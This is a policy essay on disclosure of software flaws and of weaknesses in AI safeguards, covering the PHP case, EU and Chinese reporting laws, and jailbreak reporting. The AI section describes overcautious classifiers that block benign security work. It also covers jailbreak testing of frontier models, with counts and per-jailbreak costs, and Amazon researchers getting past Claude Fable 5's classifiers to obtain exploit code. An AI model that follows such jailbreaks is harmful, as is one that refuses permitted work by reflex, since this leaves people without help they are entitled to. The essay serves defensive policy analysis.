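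Much of the danger in publication may come from the patch itself. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, counted attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers that record intrusion attempts. When a company patched a flaw that was not yet public, attacks spiked and then declined. When it patched a flaw that people already knew about, attacks fell. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so patching a secret flaw also reveals it. Honeypots mostly attract automated attacks that don't select particular targets, so they reveal little about attackers who do.

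*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) came closest to comparing full disclosure with limited disclosure. It used alerts from companies' intrusion-detection systems and grouped flaws by how the finder had disclosed them. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more of the companies, but the total number of attacks was about the same. On this evidence, full disclosure mainly moves attacks earlier, when fewer users have a patch. But finders choose how to disclose, so the two groups of flaws may have differed from the start.

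Published exploit code is a strong warning sign that attackers will exploit a flaw, but it doesn't explain attacks well on its own. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky, Adjerid and colleagues, 2020) examined about 76,000 flaws catalogued between 2009 and 2018. Attackers had exploited about 5.5% of them, and only about half of those had exploit code on public websites. Attackers evidently wrote or bought the code for the others. The study predicted which flaws attackers would use, so it can't be used to estimate how many attacks would have happened without published code. Important flaws attract both attackers and researchers who publish code, so a correlation between published code and attacks doesn't show that the code caused them.

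These studies support giving companies a private head start to fix a vulnerability better than they support silence or immediate full disclosure. Companies respond to the prospect of publication, and attacks come earlier when details are published before a fix. None of the studies measures the total harm from attacks before and after publication, so they do not settle how long the head start should be. They also examine human attackers using older tools.

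### Laws that require reports to governments

Coordinated disclosure normally limits knowledge of an unpatched flaw to people who can help fix or contain it. A law that also requires reporting the flaw to a government agency may help the agency warn others. But it also gathers unpatched flaws in one place, and the agency may belong to a state that carries out its own cyberattacks.

Governments have lost control of secret collections of software flaws before. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and built a tool to exploit it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and in May criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware worldwide. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

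The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from routers to office software. Its main requirements apply from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, which will often be before any fix exists. It must send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. All three reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

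More than 50 security experts objected to the draft of this duty in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of government agencies would get a running list of unpatched flaws, although most of the agencies could not repair the software. An agency might use the list for spying, or an intruder might steal it. The experts also feared that companies would rush out incomplete fixes, and that researchers would stop reporting flaws if a report set off a government process. They asked the EU to drop the duty. Failing that, they wanted it to forbid agencies from using the reports for surveillance or attack, and to let companies wait until a fix was public and then report within 72 hours.

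The final law kept the 24-hour deadline, but legislators made one significant change. The national team that receives a report may delay passing it to other countries' teams if it has good security reasons, including an embargo in progress. In exceptional cases, ENISA also receives only limited information at first. The duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so the list contains few flaws that no attacker knows about, but one group's attack is still a secret from the others. With less than three months of reports so far, it is too early to say whether the experts' fears were justified.

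The PHP case shows how tight the timing could be. An attempted attack, such as the one Amazon recorded on October 17, may not count as exploitation under the law. But if a manufacturer had found good evidence that day that someone had broken into its product, it would have had to submit both an early warning and a fuller notice before the patches came out on October 21.

China's rules, in force since September 2021, go much further. Companies must report any flaw in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

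| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Attackers are exploiting the flaw | The company learns of the flaw |
| First deadline | 24 hours | Two days |
| First recipient | National incident response team and ENISA | Industry ministry |
| Limits on independent researchers | None under the reporting duty | No publication before a fix without official involvement; no sharing of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker |

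In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used free software, and reported it to the software's maintainers, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw.

Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report based on Chinese official documents and websites, found that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies. Some of these are tied to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that also runs hacking operations. This is good evidence that the agency has access to the reports, but weaker evidence that it uses them in attacks, because nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a particular company's report. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) found that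 hackers based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and judged that the new rules had probably contributed. The timing fits, but Chinese hacking groups were also becoming more capable during those years.

The comparison suggests that the risk of a reporting mandate depends heavily on what triggers a report and what else the recipient does. A purely defensive agency that learns only of flaws already under attack gains little it could misuse, while one that hears of every flaw within two days and shares the reports with an intelligence service has a steady supply of new ways to break into computers.

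### How AI has changed the timing

All of these practices developed when finding a serious flaw took scarce human skill. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. It estimated that outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. At that rate, someone else is unlikely to find the same flaw during an embargo of a few months.

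In the PHP case, three groups reported the same underlying fault within two weeks. One case proves little about how often separate groups find the same fault, especially since all three were examining the same famous software with strong AI models and two were in the same OpenAI programme. But attackers may have similar tools. According to Pearlman, Calif says that it used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. If rediscovery has become common, a long embargo protects users less than it used to.

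AI has also increased the number of flaws awaiting repair. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Over 99% had no patch yet, so the company withheld the details and limited access to the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Human experts checked serious findings before Anthropic reported them to maintainers.

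Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for some of the unpatched flaws so that outsiders could check its announcement later. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a document but that does not reveal the document's contents. Anthropic promised to release the document behind each hash once a patch was out, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the maintainers. Readers can then recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the finding when it said it did. Until then, they must take the company's word that the flaw is real and serious.

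Disclosure went more smoothly in OpenSSL, a cryptography library that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Its January 2026 security release fixed 12 flaws, all of which the AI security company AISLE had found and reported privately. AISLE also proposed fixes, some of which the maintainers adopted. When a report includes a usable fix, a small team has much less work to do.

Many reports are far less useful. Between July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that someone on the team reads each report and tries to reproduce it before reaching a verdict. OpenAI's programme tries to reduce this work by having security engineers review findings first, according to *Patch the Planet*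 (OpenAI, 2026). Even a well-intentioned maintainer with a long queue can struggle to meet a fixed 90-day deadline.

Attackers also need less time to turn a patch into an attack. Google's security company Mandiant found that the average gap between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023, before the current generation of AI models. Volker Dusch, who worked on the PHP fixes, told Barnes that anyone can now make an exploit from a patch, or even from the finished program, much faster than before. Users therefore have to install a fix almost as soon as it appears, and many PHP users could not.

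Others may find the same vulnerability during an embargo, which is a reason to shorten it. But overloaded maintainers need a longer embargo, and so do distributors and hosts who must be ready on the day of release because attacks will follow within hours.

OpenAI proposed a way to manage them on October 21, 2026, based on its two months of work on PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes a plan with five stages, meant for flaws that affect many products at once:

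1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use advanced AI models to look for ways around it and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as distributors and firewall companies, get early notice.
3. Governments join the effort. For PHP these included the White House's new Super Intelligence Force and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, maintainers inform a wider group of distributors and operators.
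5. After the patch comes out, responders publish guidance and keep helping people to install it.

Maintainers decide who learns of a flaw before the public does. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. They give each organisation only the information its job requires. One firm might get signs of an attack to watch for in its network logs, while another gets a working exploit. Those involved would reconsider the disclosure date if the flaw leaked, if attackers began to use it, or if a slow repair was putting users at risk.

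The plan would probably have improved the first PHP fix, because it includes a search for related flaws. It is less clear whether the plan would have prevented the leaks. Calif found the flaw, and Chainguard had customers to protect and packages to prepare, so both would have met most criteria for early access. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to balance wide early notice against the risk of a leak, how long an embargo should run, and what to do about old versions that no longer receive updates. It has also asked whether operators might use a flaw to repair machines they own but can no longer log in to.

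The White House launched Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026 as a clearinghouse that gathers reports of software flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in August CISA and the Treasury Department added a tool meant to spot duplicate reports and help validate them. Sorting reports this way could save maintainers a great deal of work.

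Critics doubt that sorting is the main problem. Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse*, reports that analysts were already asking whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed as well as found. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws.

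It also raises the same objection as the European law. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, is a participant. If a clearinghouse receives AI-found flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, its stock of unpatched flaws will grow, making it more valuable to an intruder.

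## Reporting and publishing weaknesses in AI safeguards

Someone who finds a jailbreak may have nobody to report it to, or may first have to promise permanent silence, whereas PHP has a security team that handles reports of flaws every week. Developers differ in how much they publish about safeguards that still work. In June 2026, a dispute over one reported jailbreak left every user without access to a leading model for nearly three weeks, partly because the company and the US government had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

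### What a description of a safeguard gives away

In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of which cybersecurity requests the safety classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model should block. Prohibited uses, such as creating ransomware or sabotaging a water system, help attackers far more than defenders, so the classifiers should block all of them. "High-risk dual use" covers work such as developing exploits, which security professionals often do with a client's permission. The classifiers should block that too, until Anthropic has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers should allow benign work, such as repairing a known flaw.

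Fable still refuses many low-risk requests because Anthropic builds in a "safety margin", setting the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An attacker with an ordinary account could discover most of these limits by trial and error. The list contains no scores or sample prompts, and Anthropic warns that the limits may change. The part most useful to a criminal may be a short note on related activities that these classifiers don't cover, though separate classifiers cover some of them. Evaluators gain more from the list than attackers do, because if a tester gets Fable to find a flaw in a program, they can't tell whether a safeguard has failed unless they know whether Anthropic meant to block that request.

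In November, OpenAI (2026) released a model card for a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. The card describes the classifier's design, uses and limits, and discloses error rates as well as categories. Platforms can recognise known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier to flag images that nobody has catalogued. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no developer had previously published a model card for this kind of classifier. ROOST makes free safety software for online platforms and worked with OpenAI on the launch, so it is not neutral, but it had already campaigned for such cards.

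The error rates exposed a serious racial disparity. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Other makers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether rival products do better. OpenAI can use these averages to see what to improve, and platforms can see where they need additional protection, but an offender can't tell from them whether the classifier will catch a particular image.

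Platforms also need error rates to plan human review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. In a test set where half the images show abuse, almost every flag will be correct. But on a platform where one upload in 100,000 shows abuse, every 100,000 uploads will produce about 100 false alarms and 0.9 correct flags, so fewer than 1% of flags will be correct. A platform that knew only the share of correct flags in the test would hire far too few reviewers.

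Exact thresholds are more sensitive. Such a classifier estimates how likely an image is to show abuse, and each platform decides how high the estimate must be before it acts. That threshold is most useful to an attacker who can also see the classifier's output. OpenAI publishes the card for everyone but gives the classifier only to organisations that apply, are approved, and can review and report what it flags. This restriction is sensible because, in the research on the Grover fake-news model, access to the detector itself made the fake articles harder to detect.

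| Information about a safeguard | Value to an attacker | Value to evaluators and other defenders |
|---|---|---|
| What it should block | Small, if anyone with an account can test the limits | Separates a failure from intended behaviour |
| General design | Moderate; shows which layers of defence to expect | Lets other developers copy it and testers look for gaps |
| Average error rates | Small for any single attempt; a comparison may reveal the weakest product | Helps with choosing products, setting thresholds and planning review |
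| Exact thresholds, with access to scores | Large; shows how close an attempt came | Needed to reproduce some tests, but a developer can share them privately |

### Publishing the results of jailbreak tests

The best evidence on published designs is indirect. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' flagship models in July for FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit that also tests models for developers before release. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 guided by experts, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of these areas.

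The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. With expert guidance, the totals rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI used the tests to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds tested reliably gets practical help with these weapons or cyberattacks. According to Timm and colleagues, developers can meet the standard with defences that others have already publicly described and deployed. This favours publishing a general design, because a company with weak safeguards can copy it. Fable's results also show that a developer can describe layered defences publicly and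 still resist common attacks.

The results are less informative about determined attackers, who would gain most from seeing a design, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model by learning from its responses. FAR.AI also rightly presents its standard as a minimum rather than proof of security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

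Timm and colleagues worry that a terrorist whom one model refuses will try others, and their ranking of safeguards shows which models are weakest. But a jailbreak costs $58, so a serious attacker could find the weakest model without the ranking. Customers and regulators are much less likely to run such tests themselves. FAR.AI published the counts with two abridged examples and sent the unredacted transcripts only to the companies affected.

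Breaking the results down by type of harm showed an improvement that a single overall score would have hidden. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other areas.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

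Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was stress-testing the new model that week. Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards and got Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials and shared its report. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House on Friday, PBS reported.

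Officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter that placed the models under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

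The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* identifies this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The controls were an odd way to prevent misuse, because a rule based on nationality does not restrict American criminals. This one stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not apply it selectively.

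Anthropic thought the finding was minor. When it repeated the work with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including some much weaker than Fable, could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic said Amazon's researchers had got past blocks in the safety margin, where the classifiers stop routine defensive work as a precaution, and had not unlocked any ability unique to Mythos.

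Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's first bug bounty and founded Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request and reached a similar conclusion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the model was doing what defenders need it to do, and that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse at repairing software. Moussouris is an authority on this subject, but Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Other specialists who signed an open letter against the controls had not seen the evidence.

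The government's concerns were partly about trust in Anthropic. A person familiar with its thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports one source's claim that the company at first refused to act, which a source close to Anthropic denied. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic had revoked that access. The jailbreak may therefore have been an opportunity to issue the order as much as the reason for it.

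The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, in Anthropic's tests, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, so if Moussouris is right about the original finding, it makes defenders' work harder while doing very little to hinder attackers.

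In coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, the finder and the company usually have weeks to agree on what is wrong before anyone else acts. Here the government acted within a day. Acting that fast would have been justified if the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full abilities, since a developer can switch off a hosted model immediately and a real attack might come soon. But officials and the company needed some way to tell a jailbreak that serious from a minor one.

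Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test each new safeguard built in response. Fortune (2026) interpreted these promises as an attempt to avoid further release delays. The promises give the government regular information about failed safeguards, but they do not bind Anthropic's competitors.

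### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common measure of jailbreak severity. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores for four questions, or "axes".

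| Axis | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | Success across many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort separates knowing the jailbreak from running an attack? | The model does most of the work |
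| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the method? | It is already public, or almost anyone could find it |

An assessor adds the four scores to get an initial level, which can then be raised but not lowered. The assessor might raise it if the developer has no prospect of a fix, or if the jailbreak has already produced a critical flaw in widely used software. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

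Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, the severe Log4j flaw that an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported in 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today the gain would be zero, because the flaw is famous and every security scanner detects it. The same model behavior would now be rated CJS-0 because the gain is measured against what other tools can already do.

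This score measures marginal risk, so it too can mislead when the baseline shifts. Anthropic counts other widely available AI models as existing tools, so if one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models receive lower severity scores.

The baseline also matters to the Fable dispute. If the other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the finding would rate CJS-0, whatever its breadth or ease of use. Anthropic published the scale after that dispute, and the first axis favours Anthropic's side. Measuring uplift is still the right idea, and Amazon is helping to draft the scale. But someone other than the developer should choose the comparison models.

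Posting a jailbreak online can raise its severity level, because a public method gets the maximum discoverability score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0. This is a reasonable guide to urgency, but it could mislead a developer who treats a reporter's silence as proof that nobody else has found the method. Three groups reported the same PHP fault within two weeks, and people who look for jailbreaks often test the same few famous models.

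### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A severity scale is useful only if reports reach someone who can apply it. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme.

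In October 2025 Barton-Cooper tried reporting a universal jailbreak to xAI by email. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply. Gleave has better contacts, and developers do consider his organisation's reports, but they still dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to fix them.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" unless the company consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, findings and communications. Neither clearly permits participants to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

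That last gap could greatly increase exposure. In the earlier worked example, exposure was 13.5 for a flaw reported privately and 90 for one kept secret. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models. If the finder may tell only one company, total exposure is 13.5 for that company's model plus 90 for each of the other three, or 283.5. If the finder can tell all four, it is 54. The numbers are invented, but an agreement that stops the finder from telling the other companies, which could fix the flaw in their own models, protects the first company's reputation better than it protects the public.

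Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it opened after the suspension, is much less restrictive. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement. Participants can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure, since the government had just intervened over cybersecurity.

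Some of the difference is better justified, because a developer can't take back a published answer about a biological weapon, even after blocking the jailbreak that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would let agreements permanently bar researchers from publishing harmful outputs and full prompts. They object to agreements that also stop researchers from describing their work in general terms after a fix, or from informing governments and other developers.

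Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to companies grading reports against rubrics that outsiders can't see. A developer that has boasted of surviving outside tests has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. It may also fear that acknowledging a report will create evidence for a future lawsuit. They want published rubrics and an independent expert to hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

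FAR.AI would probably benefit if outside testers had a larger role. Much of the evidence about how companies respond comes from the two writers' own experience, but the gaps in the companies' programmes can be seen in the programmes' published terms.

### Google's objection and the case for embargoes

Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted in Barton-Cooper and Gleave), and it prefers to collect reports through its products. This reasoning has some support from Zingg and colleagues, who are doubtful about quick fixes. A 90-day deadline makes little sense if a jailbreak can't be fixed in that time.

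Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable case partly supports their argument. Anthropic blocked the reported technique almost completely in less than three weeks, using a separate classifier rather than retraining the whole model. But the technique was narrow, the company was under extraordinary pressure, and the fix increased false alarms.

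Even if a lasting fix takes years, Google could use a detailed report right away to look for misuse or restrict a feature. Its current reporting tools collect too little detail to make this possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button, which gave no acknowledgement, and a legal complaint form, which didn't promise any action. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works. FAR.AI found many cheap jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Google could learn a lot from a better reporting channel.

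Barton-Cooper and Gleave would replace indefinite silence with a time-limited embargo like those software researchers use, which would give the company a reason to act quickly. Researchers who have no acceptable way to report their findings may post them online or sell them. There is only thin evidence that requiring indefinite silence is already deterring researchers. It includes complaints on the technology forum Hacker News about OpenAI's biology bounty, one from a user who was interested in the work but reluctant to sign a confidentiality agreement.

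Disclosure is hardest when an embargo expires before a fix exists. Publishing a software flaw usually means releasing the technical details, but someone who finds a jailbreak can instead publish the fact that it exists, which model it affects, how severe it is and how long the company has had to respond. Customers and officials can act on that information, and it helps an attacker far less than the method would. It still carries some risk, because people search harder when they know there is something to find.

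### Proposals for a shared reporting system

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel (2025), summarises a proposal by 34 researchers from computing, law and policy. The proposal begins with a standard report in which a researcher would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it breaks. For a flaw in a model's answers, the report should also estimate how often the bad answer appears. Software maintainers can often confirm a bug by triggering it once, but a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single screenshot is weak evidence.

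A Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass the report to everyone who might need to act, including other developers and the sites that host models. The researchers also want companies to promise not to sue people who follow published testing rules. This matters because testing for harmful answers can violate a company's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would also grade reports, pay bounties from a fund that developers finance, and publish how long each company takes to fix its models.

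FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers at MIT, Stanford and four other universities released in July 2026, is a first step towards such a centre. It sends reports about AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process, which avoids spending years building a new institution. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the project is at an early stage and that developers can choose whether to take part. Companies that ignore emailed reports could ignore these too. A central store of working jailbreaks would also attract thieves, as a central store of software flaws does.

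Longpre and Appel want one system for many kinds of flaw, from bad mental health advice to sexual images made without consent. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks different flaws need different treatment, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates "security vulnerabilities" from "behavioral flaws". The policy took effect in August 2026 and follows a requirement of the evaluators' standard AEF-1.

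For Transluce, a security vulnerability must be clearly undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks in this category. It normally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to extend the delay and the developer is making a real effort to address the problem. It may also warn other companies whose models could have the same vulnerability.

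Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing behavioural flaws, such as flattery, deception and harmful responses to people in distress. Keeping such a flaw secret for 60 days would mostly protect the company's sales. For example, a parent who learns that a chatbot manipulates children can stop using it immediately, while the same information barely helps an attacker.

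The weak point in Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability is that it requires a feasible fix. If Google is right that many jailbreaks have no quick repair, some of the most dangerous ones do not fit the definition, although the policy lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. Transluce partly addresses this with an exception for information hazards, which lets it withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially about open-weight models, which nobody can recall. It may also hold back some of its test prompts to check later whether a developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the examples it received.

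A non-disclosure agreement can also override the 60-day limit. A developer may require Transluce to sign one before allowing it to examine a system closely. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the contract allows, but evaluators with special access may still be less free than others to publish what they find.

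## What biology learned from disputes over publishing dangerous research

Transluce's policy is to withhold details that would do more harm than good. Biologists have argued over this kind of judgement since at least 2001. Researchers, journal editors and government boards have all had to make it, and they usually chose to publish. The best-known attempt to redact a finding failed within four months.

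### Why a pathogen is harder to fix than a program

A virus can't be patched like software, so protection has to come from vaccines, drugs and tests, which take time to develop, try out, manufacture and deliver. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than any earlier vaccine, but regulators authorised them about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and most of the world waited longer for a dose.

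In the earlier worked example, publishing a flaw reduced exposure only if it sped up the repair enough to offset telling every attacker. Suppose 30% of attackers already know of a danger and a countermeasure takes 330 days from publication. Publication then helps only if secrecy would have left people unprotected for more than 1,100 days, or about three years. If only 5% of attackers know, the threshold is 6,600 days, or about 18 years. Few attackers are likely to know about a new discovery, so by this arithmetic the newest findings are often the ones to hold back.

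But the calculation includes only attackers, and a dangerous virus can also evolve naturally. Health officials may miss it if they don't know which genetic changes to look for.

Biology also has a checkpoint that software lacks. A biological threat can't hurt anyone until somebody physically produces it, as Tessa Alexanian of the nonprofit IBBIS (the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science) points out in Microsoft Research's 2025 podcast *More AI-resilient biosecurity with the Paraphrase Project*. Companies that make DNA to order can therefore refuse suspicious requests. Laboratory work is also difficult, which limits how many people could act on a dangerous paper.

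### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its usual name in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.

Bostrom divided information hazards into many types, and a few of them matter for publishing. The genome of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because the specific data are dangerous. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a danger that people could already have found. For example, Al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies kept expressing concern about them.

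Redaction works best on data. It does little to conceal an idea if the paper's conclusion stays in print, and a public dispute over what to redact draws attention to the paper. AI developers face the same problems when they decide how much of a biological test result to include in a system card.

A RAND working paper uses "information hazard" more narrowly, for scientifically valuable research findings that could be misused to cause significant harm. Much dual-use biology fits that definition, so calling a finding an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it.

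### Mousepox and the 1918 influenza virus

In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse plagues reported that they had accidentally made mousepox far more deadly. Their engineered virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some vaccinated ones. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result raised fears about human vaccines.

The scientists and their institutions decided to publish, and the *Journal of Virology* accepted the paper through ordinary peer review. The team wanted to warn others that this could happen. Critics thought the paper had advertised the possibility to people who would never have considered it. Most of the danger lay in the idea, so cutting the methods section would have done little to reduce it. Other virologists replied that earlier papers had already made the result predictable. If so, publication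 added little risk, but the warning also had little value to specialists.

The dispute and the anthrax letters of 2001 pushed scientists to prepare for the next case. Editors of leading journals announced in 2003 that they might change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended reviewing "experiments of concern". The US government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could advise but not censor.

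The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity faced its first major test in 2005. Researchers had sequenced the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the sequence to rebuild it. *Nature* and *Science* were about to publish the work when the US health secretary asked the board for an urgent review. The board unanimously supported publication, with some added text on safety and public health benefits.

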